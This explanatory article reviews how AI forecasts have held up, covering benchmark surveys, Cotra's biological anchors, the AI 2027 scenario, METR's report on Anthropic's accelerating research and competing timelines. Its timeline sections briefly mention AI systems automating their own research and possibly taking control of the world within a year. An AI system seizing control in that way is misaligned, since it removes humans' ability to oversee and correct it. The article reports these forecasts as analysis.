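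The experts' forecast implies a return to the long-run trend since 2019, with the horizon doubling about every seven months, though most of the panel may not have calculated this. If it doubled every 4.3 months, the faster rate METR had published in January, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of December. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

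Their forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours are less consistent with either trend. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by autumn 2027. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts and superforecasters must have expected progress to slow, or given a year without checking it against their answer for 2026.

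LEAP's members have also underestimated the use of AI. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

### Which forecasts came closest

The groups are difficult to rank because they usually answered different questions at different times, but FrontierMath allows one fairly direct comparison. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year. More than six months later, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was still higher than most LEAP respondents' predictions. AI Digest's respondents had less information but were right to expect a higher score a year sooner.

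In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but that could easily be chance. Three named staff members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and each lost most on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress. Consistently high forecasts do well in a year of fast progress, so their ranks aren't strong evidence of skill.

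Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. In 2022 they gave much lower probabilities than the experts did to fast progress on every AI result scored so far. In spring 2026 their forecast for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier. Both groups' 2026 forecasts were again too low, which suggests that the experts' advantage in 2022 did not come from a general ability to predict fast progress.

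Forecasting over a shorter period helps less than one might think. On MATH, the forecast made ten months ahead missed by nearly as much as the one made four years ahead. LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon for December were nearly out of date within three weeks of the survey's launch. Reasoning models completely changed FrontierMath scores within a year, yet AI Digest's respondents predicted RE-Bench almost exactly over a period of the same length. A new model or method can arrive at any time, so a forecast's accuracy depends most on whether one arrives during the forecast period.

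Forecasts that people can revise until the last minute are weak evidence of foresight. The final community forecast on the Metaculus question about MATH was 95%, almost identical to the result of 94.8%, but forecasters could already see the scores by then. The last estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was also close, at 42.4% from only 22 forecasters. We can't compare it fairly with AI Digest's 40% because we don't know when they gave it.

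An older review of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021 found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected *too much* progress, according to an analysis of Metaculus forecasts published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The questions covered AI more broadly than language models, and the review ended before Minerva, ChatGPT and reasoning models. The later pattern of low forecasts may therefore be specific to recent language models rather than typical of AI forecasting in general.

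### Few independent questions

A list of missed forecasts can exaggerate the evidence against forecasters if the misses share a cause, as the four results from the 2022 tournament show. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If a shared cause meant that either all four happened or none did, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 43 (2.3%). The truth is somewhere in between, because a better maths model probably raises the odds of both a high MATH score and Olympiad gold. The results still count against the superforecasters, but far less than the first calculation suggests.

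The exercises also overlap. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, while the AI Digest survey and LEAP both used FrontierMath. Participants read about earlier results, and some took part in more than one exercise. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before its release, so they stayed out of that question. A forecast for next year may therefore partly concern results that a company already has but hasn't published.

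### Tests chosen because they were hard

Organisers look for benchmarks with room to improve, so most questions start from a low score. This makes underestimates easier to make than overestimates. If the current score is 2% and a forecaster predicts 10%, the result can be at most ten points lower but up to 90 points higher. The reverse is true near 100%, where the AI Digest group made its one overestimate, a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Measuring errors in units along an S-curve would compare misses at low and high scores more fairly than using percentage points.

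Companies train their models with the best-known tests in mind. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Forecasting scores on such tests therefore partly means forecasting how much effort companies will put into raising them. In the 2021 contest, scores on the language-model tests rose much faster than forecasters expected, and only the score on the test of resistance to altered images fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt worried that this meant capabilities were advancing faster than safety. One image test is weak evidence for that, but it shows that fast progress on popular tests doesn't always extend to less popular ones.

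### When the test itself changes

How accurate a forecast appears can depend more on which scores the rules allow than on the quality of the forecast. In June 2023, the best allowed score on MATH was 69.6%, under rules that barred calculators and code. Within about two months, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code. The research behind the 69.6% score had also produced a method that added about ten points, but it didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded.

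Some benchmarks change during the forecast period. OSWorld's makers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven original tasks. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had published scores for two newer models that might have beaten it. The "nearly exact" forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been too low.

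Category questions have the same problem. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how much its models could help someone create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would be unable to settle the question. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, judging that GPT-5.2 met the original standard. The median respondent had given a 30% chance, which looks poor if the answer is yes but can't be scored if the question is left unsettled.

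Even a question with a clear answer may concern something forecasters consider unimportant. In research published by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of AI progress becoming three times faster. They thought AI beating human specialists on RE-Bench would be weak evidence of this, because many already expected AI to saturate the test by 2027. Evidence that AI could outdo researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would matter more, and would bring their median estimates to about 20%. No forecasting exercise has yet scored forecasts about such projects.

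## How have timelines built on trends and models held up?

Forecasts based on trends and models, like surveys, have mostly predicted that AI advances would come later than they did. The main exception is the AI 2027 scenario of April 2025, which predicted faster progress than occurred. The team that wrote it estimates that actual progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which is still closer than most forecasts. The team later moved its dates for automating AI work back and then forward. The sharpest move forward was in November 2026, after evidence from Anthropic that the team's own model had not predicted. The most important of these dates are still in the future, so the record covers only the early steps towards them.

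### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system and how much compute the biggest spender could afford in each future year. Her forecast was the first year in which that spender could afford enough.

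Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra took reference points from biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ over the first 32 years of life (about a billion seconds). That is only about three times what GPT-3's training used. At the other extreme, she put all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave these two estimates weights of 5% and 10%, and gave a combined 65% to three estimates in between. For those three, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used scaling laws to work out how much training it needs. The three differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well (seconds, hours or years).

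The date then follows from growth rates:

$$t = \frac{\log_2(R/A)}{s + p + m}$$

R is the compute needed with today's methods, and A is the most anyone can afford today. The letters s, p and m are doublings per year from rising spending, cheaper computing and better methods, which reduce the compute needed. Suppose R is ten billion times A. Cotra assumed that spending would eventually double about every two years, and that prices and requirements would each halve about every two and a half. Together these make 1.3 doublings a year, so the wait is 26 years. If the anchor is a thousand times too low, the wait grows by only eight years, so even very large errors in the anchor have a limited effect on the forecast.

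It is more sensitive to errors in the growth rates. Ho and colleagues later estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the wait in the example falls from 26 years to 14. Spending on training runs has also grown much faster than Cotra assumed, by a factor of 3.5 a year according to Epoch AI.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate research would be enough, and partly because training on short tasks looked more likely to work.

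The main objection is that the anchors may have nothing to do with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from a designed system that we can't use their totals to estimate how much the system will need. A better method can cut the requirement by any amount, and biology doesn't determine when someone will find one. The anchor based on a human lifetime has already turned out too low, since developers have trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations and none has had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the growth rates, which had little to do with biology, seem to have caused more of the error in the predicted date.

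### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors included many numerical predictions so that they could check the story against events.

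In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each of these a pace. If the scenario has a score rising by ten points over a period and it rises by six and a half, the pace is 65%. Their overall result in February 2026 was also 65%, with every category weighted equally. Weighting every prediction equally instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

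At 90% of the scenario's pace, its key year, from automated coding to superintelligence, would move to the period from spring 2027 to spring 2028. At 70%, it would run from autumn 2027 to early 2029. These dates assume a steady pace, but the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to reduce the pace and automated research to increase it.

They were assessing their own forecast, but Todd also rates the scenario among the most accurate of the period. It erred in the other direction on revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that AI 2027 described the authors' most likely course of events, not their median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so even in April 2025 the authors thought superintelligence would more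 likely than not arrive after 2027.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

Around the end of 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research and its effects. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. As AI gets better at coding and research, new methods arrive faster, so effective compute grows faster and the AI improves further.

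The model still depends on a judgment about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which was at first based on METR's time horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about one year of work, or 2,000 hours, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, which at that rate would end in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, because the model allows growth to accelerate.

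This approach has an obvious problem, which the authors admit. It isn't clear that any time horizon, however long, means that a company can do without engineers. In August they therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

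Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives May 2028. The starting value matters a lot, and the available estimates of it are far apart:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
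| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably gave estimates that were too high. A third method in the full model extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same three people chose the inputs for every method.

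### Dates that moved back and then forward

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In November 2025, after a year in which events had run behind the scenario, he was saying "around 2030". Then the group's dates began to come forward again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
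| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had published a revised, faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the required horizon from three years to one. The shorter doubling time has the larger effect, saving 16 months over the 10.7 doublings that remain after the horizon cut. The cut itself removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

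The medians leave out most of the uncertainty. In August, Lifland's central 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Both forecasts were for what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could.

### A 24-hour forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a much simpler forecast on 14 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured 50% time horizon, at just under five hours. The longest horizon had doubled a little under twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

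Cotra (2026) withdrew this forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explaining that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

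The Information has reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. If that is right, the outcome so far is well above her January median and well below her March guess. METR's faster doubling time of 4.3 months, published two weeks after the January forecast, would have given almost exactly 40 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough, because Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks for METR's November chart and think capabilities are getting harder to measure.

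Cotra also thought very long tasks might soon stop being a separate challenge. People can usually split a six-month software project into pieces that take a few weeks each, so AI systems that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. She expected this to work only partly, since planning how to divide the work can take months.

### METR's report on Anthropic

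The largest change in these forecasts came after METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff had spent eleven weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data and had held about fifteen interviews.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because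 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of redactions by Anthropic, which told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see an unchanged trend apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

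Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, when automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from her reading of Anthropic's report that the company had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different, early-warning threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed it, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

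### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argued that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Effective compute grows through bigger training runs and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

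Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra used a simple economic model in which the two matter equally and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. She put the range at four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported a twelvefold speed-up of their own work.

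Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers very hard to believe. The staff figure came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. (This fits the same square-root rule, under which seven times the speed is worth 49 times the staff.) When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of using GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which by Tadepalli's calculation would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

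Something else would then have to explain the rest of METR's estimate, and Tadepalli suggests compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, and doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast. This is the most useful objection to the 80% figure because Anthropic could settle it by publishing one number. The survey comparison is less decisive because it concerns a different company and a different baseline.

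Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had raised similar doubts earlier in the year, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it was. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

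### The update of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the total is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1.72.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it had been behind on the benchmarks and other quantities that the authors graded.

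All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

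They tried several ways of deriving the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
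| Use a simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, much of it from the same report, so an error there would move most of the dates together. The February date has a further weakness, because the authors got it by discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which left only the few that had produced such an extreme result. If so few matched because the model's structure is wrong, selecting from its runs won't fix it. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

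Automating AI research is also different from an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds people. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that automated research is near, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. An explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI yields enough extra research to produce a larger improvement next time, even without more computers.

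### Those who expect it later

Tadepalli thinks most of the disagreement is about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, and that METR's report contains no evidence about that step. An AI could be excellent at improving benchmark scores and still lack the data to learn law, management or laboratory work. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with its rivals' models during 2026, which would be odd if better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive lead in research.

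Others accept most of the evidence but give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is more alarmed and thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months.

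The AI researcher Ege Erdil has long argued for slower timelines and is one of the best-known holdouts. In an essay for Epoch AI in April 2025, he gave a median of about 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. He thinks research needs data and large experiments as well as intelligence, so automating the researchers won't by itself produce an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, an outcome close to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

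### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also gain from making their products look powerful. Todd found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, they were almost the only group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The best-known case is a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025 with no sign of this across the software industry. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, while The Decoder put it at over 90%. In October 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that the share had been above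 90% in September. The 90% prediction therefore came true at Anthropic nine to twelve months late. The prediction of "essentially all" code, due in March 2026, was wrong even at Anthropic.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Engineers still decide what to build and review the results, and in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than theirs.

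Amodei's broader forecast, of AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, has another year to run. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, much is left to do. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that September the company announced that it had met the goal. Yet in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, only 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself by the end of 2028.

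## What do past errors say about long-range forecasts?

Past errors are a good reason to treat long-range forecasts as very uncertain, but they don't show whether the predicted dates should be earlier or later. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and several of the causes are now fairly clear. Early AI researchers, by contrast, expected human-level machines decades too soon. Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far been almost unrelated to their views about later decades, so we can't simply trust whoever was right about last year's benchmarks.

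### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Progress sped up in 2024, and for the next year it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd therefore often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new rates, which made them too low.

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 shows the same mistake in numbers. The best model had a horizon of about five hours in January, and the extrapolation depends on which years you use to measure growth:

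| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 3.9 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median was much closer to the first row than to the others. She gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, although two of the three trends implied it. She says she was used to assuming two doublings a year and mostly left the 2025 rate out of her forecast. She thinks she would probably have done better by using the previous year alone.

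Todd and Cotra explained their errors afterwards, when it is easy to find a neat reason, but some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave similar reasons in advance. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar quotes a team predicting how much more efficiently developers would train image-recognition models. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and the team noted that such rates "usually revert to the mean".

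Forecasts can also go wrong by relying only on the latest data, especially when it includes a one-off jump. In May 2025, the researcher who analysed the AI Digest survey for Epoch AI expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%. The researcher now blames the error partly on reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

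### Reading scores on a straight line

Suppose the best score on a test is 2%, and one period later it is 4%. You could conclude that scores rise by two points each period, or that they double. Scores can't keep doubling for long, so a third possibility is that the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) double each period, which produces an S-curve.

| Period | Two points are added | The score doubles | The odds double |
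|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | Impossible | 57% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 72% |

After one period the three rules are almost impossible to tell apart. After five, the straight line is 28 points below the S-curve.

Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this in his early forecasts. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He reports that he had corrected both this and the averaging mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better afterwards, though he has made few since.

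Some of LEAP's forecasts fit this explanation. On the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected gains of less than five percentage points a year between 2026 and 2030. Those gains would only triple the odds of solving a problem, whereas on FrontierMath the odds rose more than thirtyfold between late 2024 and the end of 2025. But an expert who understood S-curves and expected progress to slow could have given the same numbers. Todd's account is the only direct evidence here that a forecaster was thinking in percentage points.

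The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the general tendency "exponential blindness". Its example is a paper that fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the fastest growth was over. On the day the paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. These releases show how easy it is to predict a ceiling too early, though two releases can't show that the curve will never flatten.

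### New methods and expected obstacles

The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, so it provides a rough before-and-after test of how much one unforeseen method mattered. The median FrontierMath forecasts from before and after the announcement differed by about 40 points. The two groups contained different people, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the announcement. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, had answered about a week before it. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

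Reasoning models also sped up later progress. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, the month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would therefore have become less accurate each month.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress through "grind", which takes work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Project managers can often estimate fairly well how long grind will take, because they have seen similar projects. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Forecasters who extend a trend in compute are treating AI progress as grind, which is valid only while developers keep finding ideas at the usual rate.

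**Forecasters also expected known obstacles to slow progress sooner than they did.** Teams in the 2022 tournament wrote that language models were running short of text, that technology companies were cutting costs, and that spending couldn't keep growing so fast for more than a few years. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, although Epoch AI put the figure for 2023 at about $60 million. Their forecasts up to 2050 implied that spending would grow by 6–11% a year. At 11%, costs double in a little under seven years. They have recently doubled about every seven months. (The forecast is an average over 26 years, so a long slowdown could still make it less wrong than it looks.)

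Such errors have a large effect on long-range forecasts. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts for spending and better methods into an Epoch AI model that estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Epoch AI's own figures, which extrapolate past trends, gave a median date of 2036. The experts' figures gave 2052, and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Expected growth in spending made the most difference. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two well-known AI timeline models, including Cotra's, also assumed too little yearly growth in compute and methods.

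The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes why many people in the industry came to expect a slowdown. Giving models still more time to think had become too expensive, and reinforcement learning used compute very inefficiently. Models trained to reason about maths and code had not become good at booking flights, and they didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. Over the year, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. But Cotra reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than twice that of its predecessor, which had been released only two and a half months earlier.

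Most of these obstacles were real, but 80,000 Hours points out that developers have so far found another way to use compute when one has brought smaller returns. That may not continue, because if current growth rates hold, by about 2032 AI will use so much of the world's supply of chips, electricity and technical staff that little will be left for developers to add. A slowdown could therefore still come in the 2030s, even though people were wrong to expect one in 2026.

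### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

In one test, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had little relation to their views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions from its 2022 tournament with the same person's estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

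This result means that nobody can yet point to the tournament's most accurate forecasters as support for high or low estimates of long-term risk. It doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Only a few of the questions concerned AI, and 38 answers measure a person's skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters discussed their disagreements for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

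The AI Digest survey compares the accuracy of forecasters with earlier and later AI timelines. On the benchmark questions, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher is better, and scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. People with earlier dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but neither group was clearly more accurate about 2025.

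A result can only help us choose between two views if they gave it different probabilities. In symbols,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Suppose you think human-level AI is equally likely to be near or far off. People who think it is near give a 70% chance that a benchmark score passes some threshold this year, and people who think it is far off give 60%. If the score passes, your probability that human-level AI is near rises only from 50% to 54%. Five such results would raise it from 50% to 68% if they were independent, but not as far if they shared a cause, as benchmark results usually do.

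The views can be this close on benchmarks because much of the disagreement is about what happens after a model does well on them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines are far apart. A crucial disagreement between them is over how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards machines that can do everything.

Suppose two forecasters agree that METR's time horizon must double ten times before AI has the skills for a certain job. One expects AI to take over the job a year after that, and the other expects it to take 15 years. If both assume the horizon doubles every seven months, they will predict that AI takes over the job in 6.8 and 20.8 years. If the horizon turns out to double every 4.3 months, correcting both forecasts gives 4.6 and 18.6 years. The correction shortens the first forecast by a third and the second by about a tenth, but they still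 differ by 14 years.

The tournament's forecasters may have been thinking of a gap like this. Using the superforecasters' own figures for spending and methods, Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The difference is partly due to definition, because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. Still, most of them evidently didn't expect such rapid growth to follow soon after a big enough training run became affordable.

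More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Benchmarks and real work

Past forecasting errors are more mixed than a remark by Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by both Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours, would suggest. Patel said that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. If that were generally true, forecasters would have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated real-world effects.

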